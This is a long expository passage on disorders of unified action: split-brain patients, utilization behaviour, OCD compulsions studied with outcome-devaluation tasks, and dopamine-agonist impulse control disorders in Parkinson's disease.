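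Shared surroundings may explain much of the unity of action in split-brain patients. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, scanned eight patients, six with complete cuts, at rest and during 15 minutes of film. Activity in the two hemispheres was more synchronized during the film than at rest. Two people watching the same film in separate houses would also laugh at the same moments. The physical world has a similar effect, because once one hand has opened a door, both hemispheres receive the sight of the open door.

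Before the operation, the hemispheres also belonged to one person with one set of habits and plans, and surgery does not give either of them a new aim. If each would choose to make breakfast, they need to exchange very little information to make it together. No experiment has measured how much each of these factors contributes, and they could all matter.

### Explaining an action that began elsewhere

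In 1978 Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient two pictures at the same time, a snowy house to his right hemisphere and a chicken's claw to his left. They then asked him to choose a related picture with each hand from a set in front of him. He chose a snow shovel with his left hand and a chicken with his right.

When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had received no information about the snow. Gazzaniga called the process that supplies such reasons the "interpreter". The answer is a confabulation, meaning a sincere but false explanation.

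In a less clear-cut example, Bekir and colleagues asked TJ to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern. With her right hand she could not even form a square of four, and she said there was something wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and completed most of the patterns quickly, which showed that her eyesight was adequate for the task.

The 1978 result is striking because the experimenters knew the real reason for the choice. It shows that a person can fluently explain an action without knowing its cause, and apparently without noticing that they don't know, but not that people usually explain themselves this way. A healthy speaker would know about the snowy house, and being asked "why?" puts some pressure on a patient to answer. Patients also don't always give a reason. Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" had reached his right hemisphere,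 and his comments showed no insight into why.

A good explanation is therefore poor evidence that the parts of a system were pursuing the same goal. The shovel was easy to explain because choosing it didn't conflict with anything the patient was trying to do. A hand that undoes the buttons the other hand is fastening is harder to explain, which may be why patients disown the hand instead. Wolpe and colleagues' theory that a movement feels alien when it conflicts with intact intentions would predict this difference.

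### A centimetre of fibres

On the standard account, each part of the corpus callosum has its own function. Touch information crosses towards the middle and visual information crosses at the back, in the splenium, so a partial cut should cause a partial disconnection. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, tested this idea with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow.

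*A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study that compared scans of six adult patients with those of 100 healthy adults. In four patients, the corpus callosum had been cut completely. Another had kept about 62 per cent of it, and the last, a man known as BT, had kept about 10 per cent, a strip of splenium roughly a centimetre wide. BT's surgeon had intended to cut all of it but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested.

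While the patients lay at rest, the researchers measured how closely activity in one hemisphere followed activity in the other. The complete cuts disrupted this relationship across most of the brain, but it looked nearly normal in both patients with partial cuts. BT's networks for attention and complex thought were as well coordinated between hemispheres as his visual networks, which the standard account does not predict.

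The companion study by Bekir and colleagues compared BT with three of the patients with complete cuts on five simple bedside tests. These included counting fingers at the edge of vision, making hand gestures on request, and naming objects by feel. In another test, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to show the place on the same hand or the matching place on the other.

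| Patient | Corpus callosum | Touch, same hand | Touch, other hand | Objects named, right hand | Objects named, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Bekir and colleagues define a disconnection score as the proportion correct when one hemisphere can do the task alone, minus the proportion correct when information must cross between hemispheres. For touch, BT scored 0 and TJ scored 1 − 4/30, or 0.87. BT showed no sign of disconnection on any of the five tests.

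The touch results are convincing despite the small numbers, but the naming results are less so. BT named four objects using the left hand, which counted as better than chance, and NR named three, which did not. The naming evidence that one brain was connected and the other disconnected therefore rests on a difference of one object. NR also did the block and gesture tests well with either hand, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks at home.

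BT is a single case, and nobody tested him until 70 months after surgery. He may never have had a disconnection, or he may have recovered slowly as his brain rerouted signals through the remaining strip, as the researchers suspect. Some earlier patients who kept only the splenium did show selective failures, but most of them were tested within a year of surgery, and at least one may have kept a smaller strip. BT had also had more than twice as long to recover as TJ. Time alone is unlikely to explain these differences, though, because patients with complete cuts have shown disconnection many years after surgery.

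The tests also measured whether information could cross between the hemispheres, not whether the two hands would pursue the same aim. Bekir and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may have missed what the front of the corpus callosum does.

### One mind or two

Roger Sperry, who led the early split-brain experiments, concluded that each hemisphere has its own consciousness after the operation. Marinsek and Gazzaniga also hold that surgery splits consciousness. On this view, the patient who says "dog" and draws a fire has two streams of experience and can describe only one of them in speech.

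Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, challenged the view that cutting the corpus callosum creates two conscious agents. They tested two patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut. The patients could not compare shapes across the midline, so their perception was divided. But they could report that something had appeared anywhere in view, about equally well whether they answered with either hand or in words. One patient matched pictures better when they appeared on the left and matched pictures to words better when they appeared on the right, however he responded. Pinto and colleagues concluded that a single conscious agent controlled the whole body but could not combine the two halves of the visual scene.

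Volz and Gazzaniga replied that cross-cueing could produce the same results. If the eyes move slightly towards a shape, the other hemisphere may use that movement to locate the shape. Pinto and colleagues answered that their critics had offered no substantive evidence of cross-cueing. Other researchers attributed the results to the surviving connections beneath the cortex. Either explanation would allow two agents to behave like one.

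Tests of the newer patients give some support to the older view. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's 2026 symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, Miller reported giving some of them a version of Pinto's task while tracking their eyes, and finding no sign of unified control. Edward de Haan, one of Pinto's co-authors, defended the single-agent view at the same session, saying that the type of response made no difference even when his patients were highly confident of their answers. The two groups tested different people, and split-brain patients vary, so both sets of results may be right.

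Christof Koch argued that BT still has a single mind, as integrated information theory predicts for a brain whose halves affect each other enough. But BT's bedside results can't settle how many minds he has, because researchers disagree about what such results mean.

de Haan and colleagues propose a more direct test. A patient would choose one of four options by imagining an assigned scene, and a scanner would try to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two agents choosing at random would agree about a quarter of the time. Two hemispheres with the same habits might agree more often than that, however, so agreement would be harder to interpret than disagreement.

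### How wide the channel has to be

Petrova estimates that the whole corpus callosum has about 200 million fibres, so if the fibres are evenly spread, the tenth that BT kept still has about 20 million. Showing which of five fingers someone touched requires only log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information, so the strip's capacity is unlikely to limit performance on a test like that.

What the fibres connect probably matters more. All four patients in the behavioural study still had the anterior commissure, a smaller bundle between the hemispheres, but it did not make up for the lost connection in the three with complete cuts. BT's fibres may carry something more useful than raw sensation. Bekir and colleagues note that the splenium also reaches the temporal lobes, and suggest that it may transmit abstract content, such as the idea of a spoon, instead of the feel of one. Miller told Fernandez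 that the scans showed signs of unusual routes from the front of BT's brain to the back, where signals could cross. Nobody yet knows whether a centimetre at the front would work as well, or the minimum number of fibres needed.

The patients with complete cuts manage most of daily life with even less connection. Their hemispheres share a body, a past and a view of the same room, and turning the head can often give one hemisphere the information it lacks. The patients fail when an experimenter shows one hemisphere a fact that the other needs and blocks the cues that would pass it on.

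## Utilization behaviour: using things because they are there

A patient with utilization behaviour can complete a long and orderly task, such as measuring a wall, picking up a hammer and hanging a picture, without having any reason to do it. Both hands cooperate, and there is no split of the kind seen with a split brain or an alien hand, where one part of the person is disconnected from the rest or acts against it.

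The French neurologist François Lhermitte named the behaviour in 1983. In his method, as quoted by Iaccarino and colleagues, the examiner first moved objects around at a distance, so that the patient had to make a large gesture to grasp them. Then, while the patient's hands were free, the examiner held up something useful, such as a glass, and brought it within reach of one hand without saying what to do with it. Lhermitte's patients took the object and used it, whereas a healthy person would probably ask what to do.

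### From a glass to an apartment

In 1986, Lhermitte and colleagues described 35 patients who used objects and 40 who copied the examiner's gestures without being asked. The researchers regarded imitation as the first stage of utilization. For a second paper that year, *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II*, Lhermitte observed two patients, each with damage to one frontal lobe, in everyday places including a car, a garden, a gift shop and an apartment. The patients behaved "as though implicit in the environment was an order to respond". He called this environmental dependency syndrome and considered it a disorder of personal autonomy.

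In the best-known episode, Lhermitte described his own home as a museum, which was enough to make the patients stare at the furniture and comment on each picture. The pictures would have been there whatever he called the place, so seeing them can't have been the whole trigger. The behaviour therefore differs from the grasping of SA's alien hand. A saucepan handle can prompt a grasp in someone who isn't thinking of cooking, but touring a museum depends on a belief about where one is.

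Later patients were just as sensitive to the social meaning of a place. Iaccarino and colleagues describe a former teacher whose doctors brought him into a lecture room with a board and pens. He soon began to teach the doctors. A 65-year-old politician and amateur actor took on whatever role suited the setting. Both men fell back on something they had practised for years, which fits Lhermitte's earlier observation that a patient's personality affected the form the dependence took.

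Hoffmann (2021), in *A New Environmental Dependency Syndrome Occurring With Frontotemporal Lobe Degeneration*, proposes extending the category to include Tourette's syndrome and obsessive-compulsive disorder. That seems too broad to be useful here, because it groups acts that people resist with acts that they accept as their own.

### "He wanted to do that"

People with utilization behaviour accept their actions as their own, whereas people with an alien hand disown its movements. Iaccarino and colleagues use this difference for diagnosis, so that a doctor can rule out utilization behaviour if a patient says he did not want to make the movement. The contrast is therefore partly a matter of definition, but it still needs an explanation.

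Like Wolpe and colleagues, Moore and Fletcher trace the difference to whether the patient still has access to a conflicting goal. They add that the brain infers who is acting from several kinds of evidence and gives more weight to the more reliable kinds. Both sorts of patient can see and feel their own hand moving, which is evidence that the action is theirs. A conflicting goal leads the person with an alien hand to discount that evidence. In utilization behaviour, nothing contradicts it, so the patient accepts the action as their own and makes up a reason if asked.

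Healthy people sometimes justify choices they never made. In experiments on "choice blindness", the experimenter misleads people about which option they chose, and they go on to explain why they chose it. This makes it plausible that patients work out their reasons after they act. But a patient may really have wanted to put on the spectacles once he saw them, and we can't tell from his own account whether he did.

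### Is the patient just being polite?

Lhermitte's patients who imitated the examiner explained their behaviour differently, saying they thought they had to copy him. This points to a problem with Lhermitte's method, because handing someone a glass may look like a request to use it. A patient who then uses it might have misjudged a social situation rather than lost control of his actions.

Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989), in *The origins of utilisation behaviour*, tried to remove the apparent request to use the objects. They studied a man with damage low on the inner surface of both frontal lobes. As well as using Lhermitte's method, they gave him other tasks while irrelevant objects lay nearby, without drawing his attention to the objects. He picked them up and used them anyway. They called this the incidental form, and reserved "induced" for behaviour that appears only when the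 examiner presents the object as Lhermitte did.

The man used objects most often in the short gaps between tasks, and more often during listening and speaking tasks than during tasks that occupied his eyes and hands. A theory of competing schemas would predict this, because a task that needs the hands activates schemas that inhibit the one for using an irrelevant object, whereas a listening task leaves the hands free. Politeness is a poor explanation, since he had instructions to do something else.

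Besnard's group later added a third method, verbal generation. The patient describes how to carry out an everyday activity, and partway through the examiner uncovers some objects, which may or may not be related to the activity. Talking about an action and seeing an object are supposed to both activate the same routine. But a patient who sees a coffee pot appear while explaining how to make coffee could reasonably take it as a cue to demonstrate. Consistent with this, the method's results are more closely associated with those of the induced method than with those of the incidental one.

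The induced and incidental methods may measure different things. In *Contrôle exécutif et comportement d'utilisation d'objets*, Besnard and colleagues (2009) used both methods on the same 20 patients with frontal damage and found that each form of the behaviour could occur without the other.

### Why the rates differ so much

Lhermitte and colleagues found imitation, utilization or both in 96 per cent of 29 patients with damage confined to the frontal lobes. No later study seems to have found a rate nearly as high in such patients. Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2011), in *A contribution to the study of environmental dependency phenomena*, tested 30 people with frontal damage, 20 with damage beneath the cortex and 10 with damage towards the back of the brain. The behaviour was specific to the frontal group, but the number of patients who showed it depended heavily on the method.

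In 2012, Ghosh and colleagues found utilization behaviour in 78 per cent of patients with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, and the incidental form of the behaviour in 66 per cent. They found none in patients with Alzheimer's disease, so the behaviour could help doctors tell the two diseases apart. Flanagan, Lagarde and colleagues, in *Executive and social-cognitive determinants of environmental dependency syndrome in behavioural frontotemporal dementia*, found a far lower rate in Paris. They put objects such as a pencil or a mobile phone on the desk, one at a time and without comment, while the patient was busy with something else.

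| Study | Patients | Method | Showed utilization behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh, 2012 | behavioural frontotemporal dementia | overall | 78% |
| Ghosh, 2012 | behavioural frontotemporal dementia | incidental | 66% |
| Flanagan and colleagues | 32 with behavioural frontotemporal dementia | close to incidental | 5 (16%) |
| Besnard and colleagues, 2011 | 30 with frontal damage | incidental | 0 |
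| Besnard and colleagues, 2011 | 30 with frontal damage | induced | 3 (10%) |
| Besnard and colleagues, 2011 | 30 with frontal damage | verbal generation | 12 (40%) |

Disease stage probably explains some of the gap between the dementia studies. Flanagan and colleagues' patients had mild disease and averaged 24 out of 30 on a short test of mental abilities. An earlier study by Ghosh's group found the behaviour in 80 per cent of patients, and the average score there was 17. Ghosh, Dutt and colleagues describe the disease at their Kolkata hospital as "advanced and florid" in *Using the Revised Diagnostic Criteria for Frontotemporal Dementia in India*. Severity can't be the only factor, though, because another team saw no utilization behaviour in patients who averaged 21.

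Ghosh's group also reviewed each patient's history, and relatives report this behaviour more often than doctors see it. A clinic desk with a pencil on it doesn't reproduce the conditions of a kitchen. *The clinical and anatomical heterogeneity of environmental dependency phenomena* (2013), whose procedure Flanagan and colleagues adopted, covered 18 patients with the same dementia, only two of whom used the objects.

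Lhermitte's figure of 96 per cent is harder to compare with the rest because it includes imitation as well as utilization, and imitation is often more common in the clinic. His team also centred their study on 75 patients who showed one behaviour or the other, which could have inflated the rate.

It may be a mistake to count imitation and utilization behaviour together. Of the 32 patients in Flanagan and colleagues' sample, 13 imitated, five used objects and three did both. If the behaviours were unrelated, about two patients would do both by chance (13 × 5 ÷ 32). Two of the five who used objects did not imitate, which is some evidence against the view that imitation is the first stage of utilization, although the numbers are tiny.

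The behaviour also occurs in people without obvious brain damage. Iaccarino and colleagues mention that Lhermitte saw imitation or utilization in 18 patients with major depression. In another study, boys with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder used nearby objects more than other boys, and started sooner.

### What has gone wrong

Lhermitte's explanation drew on an older theory in which the back of the brain drives approach towards things and the front drives withdrawal from them. In this view, damage to the frontal lobes removes their restraint on the parietal lobes. This accounts for reaching and grasping, but it explains much less well the museum visit or why Shallice's patient reached more often between tasks.

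Shallice and colleagues attributed the behaviour to the loss of a working supervisory system, which would leave the strongest cue to determine the action. This explains the timing of the behaviour well. But Besnard and colleagues object that the theory is about well-learned routines, and many of the gestures that patients imitate are not routines. If imitation and utilization are separate problems, as Flanagan and colleagues suspect, this objection is much weaker.

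A third explanation came from the case of CU, a patient described in *Utilisation Behaviour Consequent to Bilateral SMA Softening* (Boccardi, Della Sala and colleagues, 2002). CU had no right anterior cerebral artery. Instead, three trunks grew from the left one, and each supplied both sides of the brain. A blockage in the middle trunk destroyed tissue symmetrically in both supplementary motor areas but spared the lateral premotor areas, the corpus callosum and the cingulate cortex. CU developed severe utilization behaviour.

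Boccardi and colleagues proposed that utilization behaviour is a "double anarchic hand". In their account, which is close to Goldberg's, the supplementary motor areas inhibit the responses to objects that the lateral premotor areas produce. Damage on one side releases one hand from this inhibition, while damage on both sides leaves the person's behaviour as a whole controlled by the surroundings. Lhermitte's balance between the front and back of the brain is thus replaced by one within the frontal lobes.

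The idea explains the movements better than it explains the patient's attitude to them. People with utilization behaviour are not alarmed by their actions, although losing control of both hands should be more alarming than losing control of one. The patient in Riddoch's cup experiments had alien hands on both sides, so damage that affects both hands does not always make their actions feel wanted. Perhaps controlling one hand helps a person notice that they cannot control the other, but the loss of access to goals that Moore and Fletcher propose would explain the calm more directly.

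CU's lesion is also just one of many that can produce the behaviour. Besnard and colleagues' results pointed to the right orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, and other patients had damage to the thalamus, the caudate nucleus (part of the basal ganglia) or the white matter of the frontal lobe. These areas could all belong to one circuit, but when Iaccarino and colleagues reviewed the field in 2014, nobody had yet tested this with diffusion imaging, which traces fibre tracts.

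### A goal that arrives too late

Experiments with a man known as FK examined the competition between goals and surroundings more closely. Carbon monoxide poisoning had damaged the inner surface of his frontal lobes and parts of his temporal lobes. In *Constraints on task-based control of behaviour following frontal lobe damage* (2009), he had to search a display for a target after seeing a cue that was irrelevant to the task. Although he could repeat the instructions, he often responded to the item that matched the cue instead of the target, even when the cue was wrong every time.

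FK made fewer of these errors when more time passed between the cue and the display, when he paid less attention to the cue, and when the target was harder to distinguish. The effect of the delay is the most revealing, because extra time should not have helped him much if he had lost the goal. The researchers concluded that he could not apply his knowledge of the task quickly, so when the delay was short, whatever he had just attended to determined his response.

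Balani, Soto and Humphreys tested FK again in *Separating top-down and bottom-up cueing of attention from response inhibition* (2012). This time the cue could be a colour word in ink of another colour, as in the Stroop task. FK could not hold back the word and name the ink colour instead. But when the search display appeared, his attention went to the item in the ink colour, which shows that he had registered it.

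Balani and colleagues took this as evidence of two separate faults. FK failed to prioritise the task's goal over other things he had in mind, and failed to inhibit a wrong response once something had activated it. Repairing only his inhibition would leave the first fault in place. FK may not be a typical case of utilization behaviour, however. He also took part in a study of action disorganisation syndrome, the condition of the man who put butter in his coffee, and Iaccarino and colleagues regard botched routines as a sign that a patient probably does not have utilization behaviour.

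### Passing the tests

FK failed the Stroop task, as one would expect of someone who can't resist a cue. But CU's behaviour remained severe when tests no longer showed any sign of frontal damage. In the 2011 study by Besnard and colleagues, frontal patients who depended on their surroundings did about as well on tests of executive control as those who did not, differing only in their time on the Stroop. The 2009 study also found no correlation between this dependence and performance on cognitive tests.

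Besnard and colleagues concluded that the problem is social, and that patients use the object because they misread what the examiner wants. Flanagan and colleagues tested this by having their patients read stories in which someone makes a social blunder, then scoring how well they understood the characters' intentions and feelings. This score helped to predict imitation, as did a card-sorting test of executive control. But the two scores had opposite signs in the statistical model, even though a high score is good on both, so at least one was related to imitation in the opposite direction from what the theory behind it predicts. Nothing predicted utilization, which is unsurprising with only five cases.

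The social explanation also doesn't fit Shallice's patient well, since he used objects that nobody had offered him. The way the tests are run may be a better explanation. In a Stroop test, the examiner states the goal, and the patient has one thing to do until the test is over. Shallice's patient was at his worst between tasks. A healthy person has a goal then too, even if it is only to sit and wait, but has to supply it without help. A patient could be good at following a goal that someone else has just set and still be bad at supplying one.

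No one has tested that idea directly, and it needs qualifying because patients often continue or resume utilization and imitation after the examiner tells them to stop. In Flanagan and colleagues' study, four of the five patients who used objects stopped when the clinician told them to, and the fifth stopped but began again after a short interruption. Eight of the 13 imitators also stopped and then started again. The instruction seems to have worked while it was recent, though people with dementia could also start again simply because they forgot it.

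## Compulsions: repeated acts the person does not endorse

Mr J has had obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) for 31 years. He counts, checks and arranges things because he fears that he will otherwise lose his possessions or people who matter to him in some disaster he can't specify. His need to do this gets worse when he has contact with other people, even by telephone.

OCD usually combines obsessions (distressing thoughts that keep returning) with compulsions (repeated acts the person feels driven to perform). Someone may wash their hands until the skin is damaged. *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Gillan and Robbins, 2014) gives the example of a patient who knows that flicking a light switch does not affect whether a traffic accident happens, but feels compelled to flick it anyway. Most people with OCD have this much insight, though some do not.

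People with OCD usually know that they are performing their compulsions and wish they could stop. A person with an alien hand, by contrast, would say that she isn't the one flicking the switch, and the man who put on two pairs of spectacles accepted the act as his own and saw nothing wrong with it. According to the review *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders*, people with OCD often call their compulsions unwanted habits. Much of the research on OCD over the past 15 years has examined whether compulsions are literally habits.

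### Making the reward worthless

A goal-directed action depends on what the person expects it to achieve and whether they still want that result. A habit is a response that a cue triggers whether or not the person still wants the result. The two can look the same to an observer. For example, a rat pressing a lever for food could be doing either.

Adams and Dickinson developed the outcome-devaluation test to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets worthless to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything. Without pellets, the rat can't learn anything new about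 the consequences of pressing, so it will stop only if it remembers what the lever used to produce and no longer wants it. Rats with moderate training press less, while rats with extensive training keep pressing, which indicates a habit.

Different parts of the basal ganglia support goal-directed and habitual control. Gillan and Robbins report that damage to the part of a rat's striatum that corresponds to the human caudate nucleus makes its behaviour habitual. Disrupting the part that corresponds to the putamen keeps behaviour goal-directed, so even highly trained rats still respond to a change in the food's value. Brain scans of people with OCD often show abnormal activity in the caudate and the orbitofrontal cortex, which is one reason researchers suspected that habits play a role in the disorder.

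### Slips with fruit

Claire Gillan and colleagues adapted the test for people with OCD, including Mr J, in *Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning* (2011). Twenty-one patients and 30 healthy people saw closed boxes on a screen, each with a fruit pictured on the door, and learned by trial and error whether the left or right key opened each one. The correct key revealed a fruit inside and earned points. Both groups learned the keys about equally well.

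Twenty people from each group then took a "slips-of-action" test. At the start of each round, the researchers crossed out two of the six prize fruits, which would now lose points. Boxes appeared for one second each, and people had to open those with a valuable fruit inside and leave the others alone.

| Boxes that people tried to open | OCD | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable fruit inside | 77% | 72% |
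| Worthless fruit inside | 64% | 40% |
| Worthless fruit inside, same fruit on the door | 41% | 23% |

The 24-point difference for worthless fruit is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Patients with more severe symptoms also discriminated less between valuable and worthless fruit (a correlation of −0.56).

However, the bottom row suggests that many of the slips were failures of memory. Both groups made far fewer slips when the door showed the same fruit as the one inside, so that nobody had to remember the contents. On a questionnaire, patients knew the correct keys about as well as healthy people did, but they scored 0.78 out of 2 on the contents of the boxes, compared with 1.43 for healthy people. Forgetting can't easily explain all the slips, because patients made more than healthy people even when the door showed what was inside.

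Mr J's own comments support two explanations. He said of the keys that "my hands knew what to do", which sounds like habit. But he found the slips test too fast to do properly, so he chose to drop the harder half of the task and "just focused on getting the buttons right". The test would count the resulting errors as habits, although he had a reason for making them.

### Avoiding a shock that cannot come

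People usually perform compulsions to prevent something bad, so a test that uses rewards may miss what matters about them. In *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Gillan, Morein-Zamir and colleagues, 2014), 25 patients and 25 healthy people learned to avoid electric shocks to their wrists by responding to a warning signal. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, which made responding to that wrist's signal pointless.

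After three training trials with each signal, both groups could hold back the pointless response. After another 30 trials, the patients made it more often than the healthy group. The patients did not rate a shock as more likely than the healthy group did, and measurements of sweating on their skin showed no more fear. People who responded out of habit reported an urge to do so.

This is closer to a compulsion than the fruit experiment, because the patients performed an act they apparently knew was useless. They also did so without any earlier obsession about the signals or the electrodes.

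### A game that requires planning

Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, looked for the same weakness in the general population. They recruited 548 people online for one experiment and 1,413 for another, and had them play a game that measures how much people use their knowledge of a situation to plan.

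On each turn, a player chooses between two pictures. One usually leads to a blue screen and occasionally to an orange one, and the other does the reverse. A further choice on that screen may win 25 cents. A player might choose the picture that usually leads to blue, land on orange by chance, and win. A player who repeats whatever worked last time will then choose the same picture again. A player who plans will switch to the other picture, because it leads to orange more often. Researchers call the strength of this second pattern model-based learning.

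In the smaller experiment, each standard deviation increase in OCD symptoms was associated with 14 per cent less model-based learning. This result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), but the larger experiment replicated it. Symptoms of eating disorders and alcohol addiction showed the same relationship, but symptoms of depression and anxiety did not.

Gillan and colleagues then sorted the 209 questionnaire items into three groups whose answers tended to go together. One group, which they named "Compulsive Behavior and Intrusive Thought", spanned several diagnoses. Each standard deviation increase in the score for this group was associated with 17 per cent less model-based learning, a larger effect than for any single questionnaire.

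The effect is still modest, and poor planning alone doesn't make someone compulsive. Older participants planned less than younger ones but had fewer symptoms on all nine questionnaires. A later study of 285 patients, *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity*, included people with OCD, generalized anxiety disorder or both. High compulsivity scores predicted weaker planning, but an OCD diagnosis did not. So the large difference in the fruit experiment probably doesn't apply to everyone with OCD, and it probably isn't limited to people with OCD.

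### Strong habits or weak goals

In the toy competition over the cup of tea, the patient could drink it because the cue was too strong or because the goal was too weak. The devaluation test has the same ambiguity. A person who keeps pressing for a worthless fruit may have an unusually strong habit, or an ordinary habit that their goals fail to override.

One way to separate these is to strengthen habits in healthy people and see whether the test detects the change. De Wit and colleagues, including Gillan and Robbins, tried this in five experiments and failed each time. In one, people pressed keys for M&Ms and popcorn for either one day or three, then ate as much as they wanted of one snack. The three-day group had pressed an average of 11,407 times and the one-day group 2,105, but both groups cut back on the unwanted snack to a similar extent.

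The simplest interpretation is that these tests mostly measure goal-directed control. If so, perhaps both groups in the shock experiment acquired the habit and only the healthy people could override it. A brain-imaging version of the experiment, *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, fits this interpretation. According to de Wit and colleagues, patients who kept responding had an overactive caudate, which is involved in goal-directed control, and the researchers found no difference in the putamen.

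Other evidence points to weak goals. Gillan and Robbins describe a gambling task in which people chose between two wheels and never repeated a choice often enough to form a habit. Patients gave less weight than healthy people to how much they might regret each option. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* summarizes an experiment by Vaghi and colleagues in which patients adjusted poorly when their actions stopped affecting the outcome, even though they reported noticing the change. Similarly, FK, the man with frontal damage, could repeat his instructions while failing to follow them.

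Three days may be too short to form a strong habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which forming a habit took people 66 days on average, and Mr J has had 31 years. In a later experiment with a phone game, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. However, model-based learning was unrelated to habits in that experiment, which makes it harder to treat poor planning in the online study as a sign of a tendency towards habit.

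The test also has a more basic problem. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experimenters can mistake goal-directed actions for habits if they don't devalue the outcome thoroughly enough. For example, someone who has eaten a lot of popcorn might still want a bit more and act to get it.

### A month of practice

*Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Banca, Herrojo Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) measured habit formation more directly. For a month, 32 patients and 33 healthy people practised two piano-like sequences of finger movements on a phone. They had to perform each sequence correctly at least 1,200 times. If people with OCD form habits unusually easily, the patients' movements should have become automatic sooner.

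The patients with OCD and the comparison group reached a similar level of automaticity, although the patients' timing was less consistent. When the researchers then offered more money for a different sequence, both groups switched to it. This is strong evidence against the idea that people with OCD generally get stuck in whatever they have practised.

The patients differed from healthy people in one condition, choosing the practised sequence more often when the alternative gave the same reward but was shorter and easier. Banca and colleagues suggest that familiar actions may acquire a value of their own for people with OCD, perhaps because doing them relieves anxiety.

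The evidence for this is mixed. In another test with no money involved, patients chose an easy three-move sequence over the practised one about as readily as healthy people did. The patients who preferred the practised sequence tended to be those whose symptoms had improved over the month.

### Rituals that serve a purpose

Mr J performs his rituals to prevent a disaster. Cognitive-behavioural theories largely explain compulsions by such reasons. In these theories, according to *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, a compulsion serves a concrete goal such as avoiding harm. The person may overestimate the danger or their own responsibility for preventing it, but checking makes some sense given those beliefs.

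Gillan and Robbins propose that the compulsive urge often comes before the fear. They suggest that a person feels an urge to wash, can't explain it, and concludes that they must be afraid of germs. The new fear then gives them another reason to wash. Because they always wash, they never find out that nothing would have happened if they hadn't.

Their main evidence comes from the shock experiment. When the researchers asked patients why they had kept responding for the disconnected wrist, many called it a habit, but some said they thought they could still get a shock. Moments earlier, the patients had rated this as very unlikely. This second explanation resembles the split-brain patient's story about the shovel and the chicken shed. But the researchers collected these answers only as an exploratory measure, and a person can rate a danger as unlikely and still find it worth a small effort to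 avoid.

The goal-directed view has trouble explaining why people repeat an act so many times if they want only to be safe. One possible answer, described in *From Thought to Action*, is that a sign of danger creates a motive to wash or check, and the act fails to switch that motive off. In Norman and Shallice's theory, a schema normally keeps control until it reaches its goal. If the person never senses that the goal has been reached, the schema could keep running even though it was selected normally.

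Geana, Boisseau and colleagues (2026) point out in *OCD Compulsions as Aberrant Integration of Uncertainty* that most people with anxiety never develop compulsions, so a wish to reduce anxiety can't fully explain them. They propose that compulsions come from a fault in how uncertainty about local goals feeds into uncertainty about global ones. For example, a small doubt about whether a door is locked might grow into doubt about whether the family is safe.

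The laboratory experiments can't show which of these views is right, because they devalued fruit, snacks and shocks, but not relief from dread. Gillan and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that patients might be insensitive to the direct results of an action but still sensitive to a broader goal such as relief. A ritual could also begin as a way to feel safe and become more automatic over the years.

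The two theories imply different kinds of incoherence. If a compulsion is a habit, a routine that serves none of the person's goals is overriding them. If it is an attempt to get relief, the person has two real goals, to feel safe now and to be free of the ritual, and keeps acting on the first. The evidence for weak goal-directed control is better than the evidence for unusually strong habits, but it comes mostly from artificial tasks and is compatible with either view of the rituals.

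### Drugs that change what people want

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Some patients who take them develop impulse control disorders, in which they gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex to a harmful degree.

The largest survey of the problem, DOMINION, covered 3,090 patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers selected them at random from clinics in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about four behaviours. MDedge's *Parkinson's Tx May Raise Risk of Impulse Control* gives the rates.

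| Disorder | Taking a dopamine agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

The rates of the individual disorders among people on the drugs add up to more than 17 per cent, so some patients had more than one. A drug manufacturer paid for the study, which if anything makes the unfavourable result more believable.

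DOMINION compared different people at one point in time, so it can't prove that the drugs were responsible. MDedge reports that the odds of a disorder were also higher in patients with a family history of gambling problems, by a factor of about 2.2, and somewhat higher in those who took larger doses of levodopa, another Parkinson's drug.

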